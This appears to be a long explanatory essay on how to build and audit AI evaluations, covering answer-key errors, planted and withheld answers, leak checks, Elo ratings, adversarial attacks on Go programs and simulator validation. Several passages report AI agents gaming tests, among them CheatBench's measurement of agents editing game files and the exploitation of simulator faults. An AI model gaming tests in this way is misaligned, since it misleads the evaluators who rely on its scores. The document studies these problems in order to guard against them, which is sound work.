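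The same bias affected Huang and colleagues' test of their own fact-checking agent on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. The agent agreed with the answer key on 159 of 188 claims, or 84.6%, and reviewers examined only the other 29. In 12 of those, the evidence in the dataset did not support the recorded label. Experts could settle 10 of the remaining 17 and sided with the agent on 4, or 40%. Huang and colleagues counted the agent as correct on all 12 claims with unsupported labels and, by applying the 40% rate, on about 7 of the other 17. This raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%.

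This estimate is too generous. Weak evidence for a label does not prove that the opposite label is right. The review also could only raise the agent's score, because nobody checked the 159 agreements. If 5% of those agreements were shared errors, the estimate would fall to about 90%.

An audit that examines only failures also misses tests that accept bad work, because the bad work passes. For example, τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 audit of tests for AI agents quoted in a comment under *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. (Models that deliberately exploit such gaps are a separate problem.) In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review found only 4.1%.

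Experts can find errors that the model and the answer key share by answering a random sample of the questions on which the two agree. They should see neither the key nor the model's answer, because reviewers tend to defer to answers they are shown. The sample should also include some disputed questions, so that the experts can't guess which are which. In a pilot for DeepFact-Bench, second annotators who were slightly outside their field often went along with the first annotator, which increased agreement without making the labels more accurate.

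Checking a few hundred questions is enough for a useful estimate of the number of shared errors. B and the key agree on 923 questions and are both wrong on 30 of them, so a sample of 200 of these questions should contain six or seven shared errors. If the experts find six, the estimate is about 28 in total, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 59. If they find none, the shared error rate is probably below 1.5%. Experts also miss some errors, and testing them on questions with known answers can measure how many. If they catch only 60% of known errors, finding six suggests about ten errors in the sample and 46 overall.

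Zhai and colleagues had experts examine every question, which avoids sampling error but takes much more work. The experts could see the recorded answers, so the review was not blind.

### Telling a hard question from a broken one

When every model fails a question, the spread of their answers can help show whether the key is wrong. If five models give five different answers, the question may be hard or vague. If they all repeatedly give the same answer with high confidence, an error in the key is more likely. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28, because the model had often been confident and right but marked wrong. Agreement between models doesn't prove that the key is wrong, though, because models that learn from similar text can share a misconception.

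The next step is to check whether a solver has enough information. OpenAI gave its investigating agents each project's full code so they could check this. A solver can be expected to work out an unspecified function name when the neighboring code makes the convention obvious, but the task is broken if the hidden tests require a name that nobody could infer. For a written question, an expert can list every assumption the answer needs and ask whether specialists would take each one for granted.

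Reviewers who couldn't have solved a problem can often still check its reference solution line by line. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The key's answer was less than 1, on the grounds that rounding differs between computations on a graphics processor. The acceptance probability is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, capped at 1, so it is exactly 1 for identical models. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to 1. The original answer could be defended for real hardware, so they might have done better to also specify that the question was about the theory.

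A question can contain an error even if a model answers it correctly. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a public problem with a garbled formula that nobody had reported. Models had apparently inferred the intended formula from the context.

Correcting a flawed question can show how much of its difficulty came from the flaw. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the corrected questions in Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 43.3% on the whole revised exam. The corrected questions were therefore easier for it than the average question, and errors had caused much of their apparent difficulty.

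Some questions stay undecided. Zhai and colleagues publish their 689 uncertain questions separately, stating why each is uncertain and what expertise would resolve it. An evaluator can score models with and without such questions. If the order of two models changes, the evaluator cannot use the test to rank them. Questions on which experts legitimately disagree also need separate treatment, because correcting the key will not settle them.

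## Building tasks whose answers are known in advance

Many errors get into an answer key because someone has to solve each question before recording its answer. Evaluators can avoid this by starting from the answer. They can choose a solution and build the problem around it, ask about a true result that nobody has published yet, or have a computer calculate a value that no person could work out by hand. The evaluators then have information the model lacks, so they don't need to be better than the model at solving the problems.

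### Planting the answer

A planted answer is a solution that the evaluator fixes before building the task. The factoring questions mentioned earlier, which an evaluator makes by multiplying two primes, work this way. For a coding task, the evaluator takes a working program, changes one line so that it misbehaves, and asks the model to find the bug. For a task in scientific reasoning, the evaluator chooses a law, generates noisy measurements from it and asks for the law. (Simulated worlds extend this idea to whole environments.)

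The construction guarantees that the planted answer is correct, but other answers may be correct too. Suppose an evaluator lists the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 45, 52 and 67, secretly picks 14, 38 and 67, and asks which numbers on the list add up to 119. A model that answers 52 and 67 is also right, because 14 + 38 = 52, but a grader that compares this answer with the key will mark it wrong. A program that tries all 127 possible selections finds exactly these two solutions.

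The simplest remedy is for the grader to ignore the key and check whether the chosen numbers are on the list and add up to 119. The same kind of check also works for unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem in its open-problems collection comes with a program that tests whether a proposed object has the required properties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in that collection have no solution. Planting an answer avoids this uncertainty by ensuring that at least one solution exists.

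Sometimes the evaluator needs a task to have only one correct answer. A factoring task does if the evaluator multiplies two primes, because a number has only one set of prime factors. If the evaluator instead multiplied 51 by 77 to get 3,927, a model could correctly answer 33 × 119. When the task is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total, uniqueness depends on how many digits the numbers have. If the evaluator adds up about half of 40 random numbers of up to six digits, typically more than 100,000 other selections give the same total. If the numbers have up to 20 digits, the chance that any other selection matches is about two in a billion.

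Many possible laws fit any finite set of measurements. If the data are the squares of 0, 1 and 2, the formula x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits them as well as x² does. At x = 3, however, the first formula gives 15 and the second gives 9, so the evaluator should grade predictions for new values of x. A planted bug may also have several good repairs, so the evaluator should run the program's full tests on whatever repair the model proposes.

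Evaluators can make planted tasks harder almost without limit by using longer primes, longer lists, subtler bugs or noisier data. They can also generate a fresh set for every model. But planted problems can be much easier than natural ones of the same size. For example, using 20-digit numbers in a list of 40 makes the solution unique, but it also makes the problem vulnerable to lattice reduction, a codebreaking technique that works best on short lists of very long numbers.

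Factoring problems can also be easier than they look. The number 8,633 took twenty-four trial divisions by the method described earlier, but a trick for finding factors that are close together solves it in one step. The first whole number above its square root is 93, and 93² is 8,649, which exceeds 8,633 by 16, or 4². The factors are therefore 93 − 4 and 93 + 4, or 89 and 97. The trick works just as quickly on a product of hundreds of digits if its primes are close enough, so an evaluator who multiplies two consecutive primes has made an easy problem.

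To test for this, the evaluator can run the best specialised methods on the planted problems and compare the model's results on planted and natural problems. Old bugs from real software projects are useful natural problems because their fixes are on record. If a model finds 90% of planted bugs but only 60% of real bugs in programs of similar size, the planted score overstates its ability to find real bugs.

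Building a task this way can also leave traces that reveal the answer. An inserted line may have slightly different spacing from the lines around it, or a planted law may have suspiciously round coefficients. A simple classifier that sees only surface features, such as line length and formatting, can detect these traces. If each program has 20 functions and one contains the bug, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. A classifier that succeeds 30% of the time is using a trace that a capable model could use too. An uneven balance of answers can also be a trace, as it was among DeepFact's hidden claims, where "unsupported" was usually the right label.

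### Withholding a measured result: CASP

An evaluator who withholds an experimental result doesn't need anyone who can solve the problem, because the experiment supplies the answer. For decades nobody could reliably calculate a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, but laboratories could measure it by methods such as X-ray crystallography. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, laboratories gave the organizers the sequences of proteins whose structures they had just solved, or soon would, but had not published. Research groups submitted predictions, and independent assessors compared them with the measured structures.

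CASP's organizers could not choose how difficult the proteins would be, because they relied on whatever laboratories were working on. Instead, they sorted the proteins by how closely they resembled known structures. They also could not require an exact match, because measurements contain errors and proteins flex. CASP's main score lays the prediction over the measured structure and averages the percentages of positions that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured locations. If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84.

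In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, and the organizers regarded scores of around 90 as comparable with experimental accuracy. At that level, a gap between prediction and measurement could come from an error in the measurement. One laboratory used AlphaFold 2's prediction to improve a structure that the laboratory had already solved. Withheld measurements can therefore show that a model is as accurate as the experiments, but showing that it is more accurate requires measuring again more precisely.

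### Withholding a proof: First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for mathematics, although a person has to solve each problem first. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had an unpublished proof of roughly five pages or less for each. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later. Encryption kept the answers hidden, and posting them in advance meant nobody could change them after seeing what the models produced.

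Someone who already has a proof can have a large advantage over someone who sees only the question. The geometer Richard Schwartz, who contributed a problem to the second batch, had worked on and off for about four years on a closely related conjecture about Möbius bands. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution could settle the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might work on the problem for years.

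The first batch was an informal experiment open to anyone. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit. The results are therefore much better evidence of what models and mathematicians could do together than of what a model could do alone.

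In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves, with no human input and a 24-hour limit. An expert had already refereed each human proof. The problem authors had also given each candidate problem to several strong models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten that the organizers chose. Thirty experts then graded 39 anonymized solutions, with two or three referees for each. Seven problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

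The third batch allowed longer human proofs, of up to 12 pages (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). In October, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several models many times, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and at least one system solved each problem. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two fewer in the second batch. Ten problems are too few to measure such a change well, because a system that solves 70% of problems like these in the long run will solve at least nine out of ten about one time in seven.

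A withheld proof differs from an ordinary answer key because a theorem can have many proofs. One system solved a second-batch problem about random differential equations using an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Another problem was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality holds. The human proof covered values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions that appeared to be new. A grader looking for the human argument would have rejected this proof, but all three referees accepted it with minor revisions.

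The wording must also exclude answers that are correct but worthless. A first-batch question asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe, can build such a process for any distribution from its formula, so the question ruled out using that formula. Models used the recipe anyway, sometimes replacing the forbidden formula with an equivalent one. An evaluator can look for such loopholes by running several models on a draft question and asking its author whether any technically valid answer defeats the question's purpose.

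Many of the questions ask whether something is true, and guessing would get half of those right on average. Requiring a proof makes guessing pointless, but it encourages models to submit arguments that only look convincing. The third batch therefore introduced negative marks. Each solution was scored from −1 to 1 for correctness, with 0.5 as the pass mark and zero for submitting nothing (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

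### Checking for leaks

Withholding an answer only works if the answer isn't already public, and the person withholding it may not know that it is. For one question in the first batch, the mathematician Martin Hairer had long ago posted a brief sketch of a proof on his homepage. A model quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof. On another question, a model's solution was more efficient than the one by the question's author, Tamara Kolda, who then searched the literature and found the main idea in an older paper.

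Solvers can also use published work that is close to the withheld result. Three systems solved Schwartz's problem by translating his earlier published proof into the new setting, some of it line by line, including his labels, and without properly crediting him. Schwartz had anticipated this approach. Translating a proof this way takes mathematical skill, but it differs from finding the central idea.

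The best time to look for leaks is before the test. In the second batch, the organizers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a reference that nearly settled it. Screening problems with a model can itself leak them if the model's developer keeps the conversation. For the first batch, Google kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second, the organizers used only services that kept nothing, which ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest OpenAI model at the time. That model later solved five of the ten problems, so the stricter secrecy weakened the screening.

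Once a test is in use, evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on problems the developer hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for the 290 problems that then made up the three easier tiers. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of them, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

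This comparison offers only weak reassurance. The 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to 25 points, so a leak worth 15 points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI also had the questions for all 290 problems, and the comparison cannot detect any advantage from practising on them. It would also miss a leak through the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the hardest problems apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

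Comparing a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends has similar limits. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, splits its results this way but warns that dates alone can't rule out contamination, since research findings may circulate before publication. Once the answers are public, an evaluator has to control what models with web access can read. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused second-batch solutions to test automatic graders. Its agents could not open GitHub or the First Proof website, and the researchers checked which sites the agents had visited.

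### Computing a single value

Some questions have a short answer that takes a long calculation to find. For example, an evaluator can ask how many selections from the earlier list of 40 six-digit numbers add up to a given total. There is only one correct count, which a program can compute exactly but even a statistician working by hand could only estimate. Asking which numbers add up to the total would make a worse puzzle, because there are so many solutions.

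FrontierMath uses this format for research-level mathematics. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), contributors to its hardest tier report that the answer to each of their questions, however abstract, had to be a single exact number of at least some 20 digits, so nobody would need to check a proof. That made it possible to grade hundreds of problems, whereas each batch of First Proof has ten. Epoch AI has models submit a short program that returns the answer, usually an integer or a symbolic expression, and limits its running time to 30 seconds so that a model can't submit a long brute-force search instead of an answer.

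A computed answer is less certain to be right than a planted one. The computer does the arithmetic correctly, but the question writer still has to work out what to compute, and the many corrections to FrontierMath show how often that goes wrong. A second derivation by a different route is the best protection, and writing out the first one in full also helps. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Bóna and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 questions with short exact answers from 49 mathematicians and required a worked solution for each, mainly to make the contributors check themselves. Several found mistakes in their questions this way.

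Authors can make a problem harder by chaining steps. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a FrontierMath problem whose answer, a large integer, requires seven conceptual steps. Only one of eleven independent attempts was correct, although between them the attempts covered most of the steps. A model that gets each step right 71% of the time would complete all seven about one time in eleven. A low score on such a problem may therefore mean that the model is unreliable over long arguments, rather than incapable of any one step. Recording which steps each attempt completed, as Naskręcki did, distinguishes unreliability from inability.

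The Leipzig group tried to control difficulty by accepting only questions that at most three of five current models answered correctly. In May 2026 the best model solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single run. By September the best solved 91, and only one question had gone unsolved in every round. Some of the increase came from letting the September models search the web and run code. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 90 questions with code and 68 without. Even so, Balakin and colleagues conclude that they can no longer learn much about the best models from exercises based on published research.

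### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A short answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a case from 2025. A problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. The answer, surprisingly, is 3. Google's model gave it in four of ten tries, each time with a completely incorrect argument. The problem had been public for some time, so the model may have remembered the number.

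Models can also get the right answer by extrapolating. On a variant of a public FrontierMath problem, the same model sometimes worked out the first few cases and correctly guessed a general formula from them, without understanding why it held. Mathematicians often find formulas this way too, but they then have to prove them.

A twenty-digit answer prevents blind guessing, but a model can still get every digit right by inferring the correct formula from a pattern. Authors can guard against this by choosing a case where the obvious pattern breaks down. The Leipzig contributors had to write questions whose answers a reader couldn't realistically guess even with several tries, but some questions had only a few possible answers. Repeated attempts make a lucky guess more likely. If a question has ten plausible answers, 20 independent random guesses have an 88% chance of including the right one.

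An evaluator can measure guessing by asking a model for 20 quick answers to each question, with no working, and then discard the questions it repeatedly gets right. An expert can also read the reasoning behind a random sample of correct answers. If the reasoning is wrong in 10 out of 50, about a fifth of the score comes from something other than the skill the evaluator meant to test.

### Choosing tasks because they can be built

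Requiring answers that are easy to check also limits what a test can cover. *FrontierMath Erdős* argues that benchmarks which depend on easily checked objects "cannot be used to test most of research mathematics", where the usual product is a proof. Questions with numerical answers are biased towards calculation. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that o3-mini-high, an early OpenAI model, scored 28% on the FrontierMath problems then rated hardest, barely below its overall average, and infers that many of them needed fewer ideas than their rating suggested.

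Some statistical evidence supports this. Epoch AI asked problem authors to rate how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each problem required. Deep Think did worse on problems rated high for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but the creativity ratings hardly predicted its results (−0.09). The problems may have required little creativity, or the model may have used its knowledge of the literature to make up for a lack of creativity. Authors may also misjudge how much creativity their own problems require.

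An evaluator can check how much the selection matters by drawing a random sample of questions that people in the field are working on and counting how many would fit the test's format. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes its mathematical conjectures from such a sample. If only one in ten questions would fit, the score describes only that tenth. Experts can then grade models on some of the remaining questions, and if the models rank differently there, the test's ranking does not hold across the field.

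First Proof is closer to ordinary research because it accepts proofs, but it can still only use questions that someone has already formulated and answered in a few pages. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things. They have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether a model can find them.

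## Using simulators and games to decide who is right

Unlike a planted answer or a withheld result, which settles a question the evaluator chose in advance, a simulator lets the evaluator score actions that nobody anticipated. The model acts, for instance by moving a chess piece or changing the speed of a simulated conveyor belt, and a program computes what happens next. This repeats until the game or run ends. The evaluator then reads off the result, such as a checkmate or the number of finished parts, without needing to know what the best action was.

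The rules of chess and Go define those games completely, but a simulated factory, market or computer network only approximates a real one. A model can therefore succeed in the simulation by doing things that would fail in reality.

Even an exact simulator must be protected from tampering by the model it tests. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat, includes 30 chess puzzles and 20 Go positions in which the agent can edit the files that control the game or its opponent. A judge counts these edits as cheating, as well as attempts to get help from another chess or Go program. To measure playing strength, an evaluator should run the game on a separate machine that accepts only moves from the agent.

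### What an Elo rating measures

Elo ratings express strength as a single number, calculated from the results of games. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. After each game the winner gains points and the loser drops some, and the change is larger when the result is a surprise. (The statistical models that estimate question difficulty, which a later section covers, use a similar formula.)

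*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates a rating of about 4500 for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, when it searches 512 positions per move. The top human player's rating was 3845. Under the Elo formula, that 655-point gap gives KataGo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−655/400)), or about 0.98, so it should win about 98 games in 100 against that player.

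Wang and colleagues made that prediction without using games between KataGo and the top human. They started from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that it was 400 points stronger than the best human, then added and subtracted the gaps between pairs of programs until they reached KataGo. But 20 straight wins are statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%, which would mean a lead of only about 280 points. The calculation also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if program A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin.

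Handicaps can measure a large lead more directly. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, a result few people in the Go world had expected. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin began the deciding game about 18 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning, and had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. A program's estimate of the chance of winning normally assumes equally strong players, so Shin's loss of one game in three suggests that KataGo is still stronger. Three games are too few to measure the lead, but an evaluator could adjust the handicap until people win half their games and report that handicap as the size of the lead.

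A program that is far better than people can still make mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo on positions simple enough for an exact solver to calculate the correct result with certainty. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver.

Ratings also depend on the opponents. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board, so even excellent play involves gambles. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game. Obscuro sometimes chooses a tactic that wins at once at least half the time but leaves it well behind otherwise. This is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a slower plan would be safer against a weak one. A program built to exploit weak players might therefore earn a higher rating than Obscuro in a pool of weak players and a lower one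 among experts. Any beginner who plays a certain opening can sometimes beat Obscuro, so a single loss to a weak player doesn't disprove its superiority. Losing nearly every game to the same opponent would be much stronger evidence against it.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, players surround territory with stones and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's weights.

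The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from making such passes and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture.

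The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet a rating based only on its games against KataGo would exceed 5100, more than 1,200 points above the best human. No set of Elo ratings can describe a cycle in which the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the novice.

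The adversary found the trick by practising for about a million games against an opponent that never learned, which might seem unfair, but people could then use the trick themselves. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 against a leading KataGo-based program on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

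### Attempts at defense

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against this version and against two defenses of their own. One put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was causing the weakness.

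All three defenses failed. New adversaries won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, 42% against the program with nine rounds of retraining and 78% against the vision transformer, with the defended programs searching 65,536 positions per move. The adversaries all used variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

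Known attacks made the retrained program look more secure than it was. It lost only a few percent of games against the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. Retraining still made attacks harder, since the same adversary won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

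KataGo's rating supports the claim that it beats people who play in the usual way. It does not support the claim that KataGo understands every position better than people do, because even beginners can see the danger to the ring. To support a broader claim, an evaluator should freeze the program, train new adversaries against it, and report how much computing power they used and how often they won. The same goes for an AI model that has beaten every available opponent in a simulated negotiation. (Looking for contradictions in a program's own judgments, which a later section covers, is another way to find weaknesses without a stronger player.)

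### Checking a simulator against the world

An approximate simulator can contain programming mistakes or represent the world inaccurately. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports checks of SimuLean, a factory simulator that AI agents can use. After every change to the code, the results of 43 small test models must match stored values to within one part in a million. This catches accidental changes, but it misses any mistake already present in the stored values.

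Queueing theory provides an independent check because it has exact formulas for simple waiting lines. Of 15 values calculated from such formulas, 12 fell within SimuLean's 95% confidence intervals. Three or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time if the intervals were independent. However, the three misses came from the same sample of random arrivals, and the simulated values were all within 0.5% of the theoretical ones, so the misses are no cause for concern. These checks are good evidence that SimuLean calculates correctly, but only measurements from a real factory can show whether it behaves like the simulation.

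Where real measurements are scarce, an evaluator can compare a fast simulator with a more detailed one. *BOOMerang* (2026) compares how many clock cycles each of 87 short programs takes on a fast simulator and on a detailed chip design. Its target is an average error of at most 1.5%, with errors below 1% counted as zero. A simulator could meet this target with a 130% error on one program if the other 86 matched, so the evaluator should also check the largest errors and include programs like those the chip will run in practice.

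The next step is to vary the simulator inputs that the evaluator doesn't know precisely. Suppose a model's factory layout produces 105 parts an hour in simulation and an expert's produces 100. The simulator assumes that machines break down every 50 hours, but maintenance records are consistent with anything from 30 to 70. If the model's layout produces 92 parts an hour with breakdowns every 30 hours and the expert's produces 95, then whether the model's layout is better depends on the actual breakdown rate, which the records don't establish.

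The evaluator also has to look for behavior that exploits a fault in the simulator. Models try many unusual actions, so they may find faults that ordinary users never would. A few faults in SimuLean were found while agents were using it. If a simulated robot gains speed without using energy, or a factory ships more parts than its materials could make, the result is false however high the score. Rerunning the best solutions with smaller time steps, or in a different simulator, can expose less obvious faults.

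Finally, the evaluator should test some of the solutions in the real world. Testing only the top-scoring solution is a poor guide to the simulator's overall accuracy, because choosing the highest score also selects for errors in that solution's favor. If 100 designs are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3%, the top-scoring design will look about 7.5% better than it is. Testing a random sample of the other solutions shows how large the errors usually are.

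### SimuVerity

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well automatic scores from simulations match engineers' judgments. The benchmark uses Simulink, software in which engineers build simulations of machines and control systems from connected blocks. It has 101 tasks from ten fields of engineering. In each task, an AI agent must build a simulation that meets a written specification, such as one for an electric axle that recovers energy when braking.

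The evaluator first checks that the agent's simulation exists, runs, and contains the required parts and connections. It then runs the simulation through test scenarios the agent has not seen and scores up to six qualities, including accuracy, robustness and recovery from disturbances. The overall score is a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any quality makes the overall score zero. One axle simulation scored about 100 on four qualities, 78 on the realism of its mechanisms and 72 on its response to controls, for an overall score of 88.

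Some scenarios guard against faked behavior. An agent could produce a perfect speed curve by playing back a stored one, which would not respond to changes in braking demand. The axle tests therefore reduce the demand and check that torque and speed change accordingly.

To check the scores, two engineering experts independently rated 30 simulations built by Claude Opus 4.8. The experts saw the specification, the simulation and its output, but not the automatic score, and they had no part in designing the evaluator. They rated each simulation from 1 (clearly fails the requirements) to 5 (clearly meets them). They gave the same rating to 21 simulations, differed by one point on seven, and differed by two points on the other two. Their weighted kappa was 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

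The automatic scores ranked the simulations in nearly the same order as the experts' average ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.98). The two experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Averaging two ratings removes some of their noise, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the evaluator is more reliable than an expert. A fairer comparison uses each expert's ratings separately, which gives correlations of 0.88 and 0.94. The evaluator therefore agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

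The sample makes high agreement easier to achieve. Zhang and colleagues chose simulations to cover the range of scores, and 12 of the 30 had scored zero. Experts and evaluators can easily agree that a broken simulation is worse than a good one. Among the 18 with scores above zero, the correlation was still 0.88, so the agreement doesn't depend only on obvious failures. But all 30 came from one AI system, and the evaluator might handle another system's mistakes less well.

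A rank correlation also doesn't show what a particular score means, because it would still be 0.94 if the evaluator halved every score. To learn whether a score of 70 is good enough for practical use, Zhang and colleagues would have to compare scores with the experts' judgments of whether each simulation met its requirements.

The more important limitation is that the experts and the evaluator relied on the same simulation output. If Simulink's battery equations underestimated heating, both could approve a battery that would overheat. The study supports the way Zhang and colleagues turn output into scores, but it doesn't compare the output with physical measurements. Agreement with experts also can't show that the evaluator is right when the experts are wrong.

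Running the simulations was a much better test than comparing them with a reference solution. Opus 4.8 delivered 95 simulations in its first run. Experts judged 39 of them to be close in structure to the reference, yet seven of those 39 scored zero. Half of the 24 highest-scoring simulations differed substantially from the reference. But the scores missed at least one thing that matters to engineers, the readability of the diagrams. Eight of the 31 simulations that scored 70 or more had diagrams so disorganized that a person would struggle to read them.

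Opus 4.8 also relied heavily on Simulink while building its simulations. On ten tasks it normally did well, its average score fell from 78 to 8 when it could no longer run simulations. Practising on the simulator that later scores the work is realistic, since engineers do it too, but it gives a model more chances to find the simulator's faults. Hiding the test scenarios, as Zhang and colleagues did, protects against tuning to the test but not against faults in Simulink.

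### When a simulated win carries over

A simulated win supports a claim about the real world if the lead is larger than the simulator's measured error in similar conditions, persists across the plausible range of unknown values and holds up in a sample of real trials. If the factory simulator's output is usually within 1% of real measurements, the model's five-part lead at every plausible breakdown rate would be good evidence that its layout is better for that factory. A few real trials would then guard against faults that nobody had thought of. (The next section covers cases in which evaluators can score real outcomes directly.)

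Without those checks, the win supports only a ranking within the simulator. SimuVerity provides a fairly solid ranking of this kind. Opus 4.8 scored 42.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7, too close to rank, while the next system scored 28.4. The top two also stayed well ahead under three other ways of combining the six qualities. These results show which systems build better simulations by SimuVerity's standards, but not whether a machine based on one of those simulations would work.

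A simulator's ranking is more likely than its scores to hold in the real world, but only if the simulator's errors affect all competitors similarly. If it overstates every factory's output by 10%, the best layout still ranks first. In a market simulator that replays recorded prices, however, a trader's own orders never move the price. The simulator will be fairly accurate for a strategy that trades in small amounts, but it will overstate the profits of one that places huge orders, so it may rank the worse strategy first.

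## Scoring by outcomes such as proofs, running code, forecasts and follow-up

When a model's work leads to a result that people can check or observe directly, an evaluator can score it without a simulator. Evaluators can run a proof through a proof checker, time a program, or wait to see whether a forecast event happens. In medicine, researchers can follow patients and count how many fall ill. These results establish whether the model's answer is correct without an expert's opinion of it, but they often cover less than the evaluator wanted to know.

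### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. For example, an author might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to 2k for some whole number k. The author writes the two numbers as 2j and 2k, rewrites their sum as 2(j + k), and concludes that the sum is even. Every proof must pass Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step. Here it checks that the rewriting follows from a rule already proved, that j + k is a whole number, and that the last line fits the definition of "even". An author can leave a gap only by inserting a visible placeholder or an extra axiom, and anyone can search for both.

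Authors can also cite anything in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

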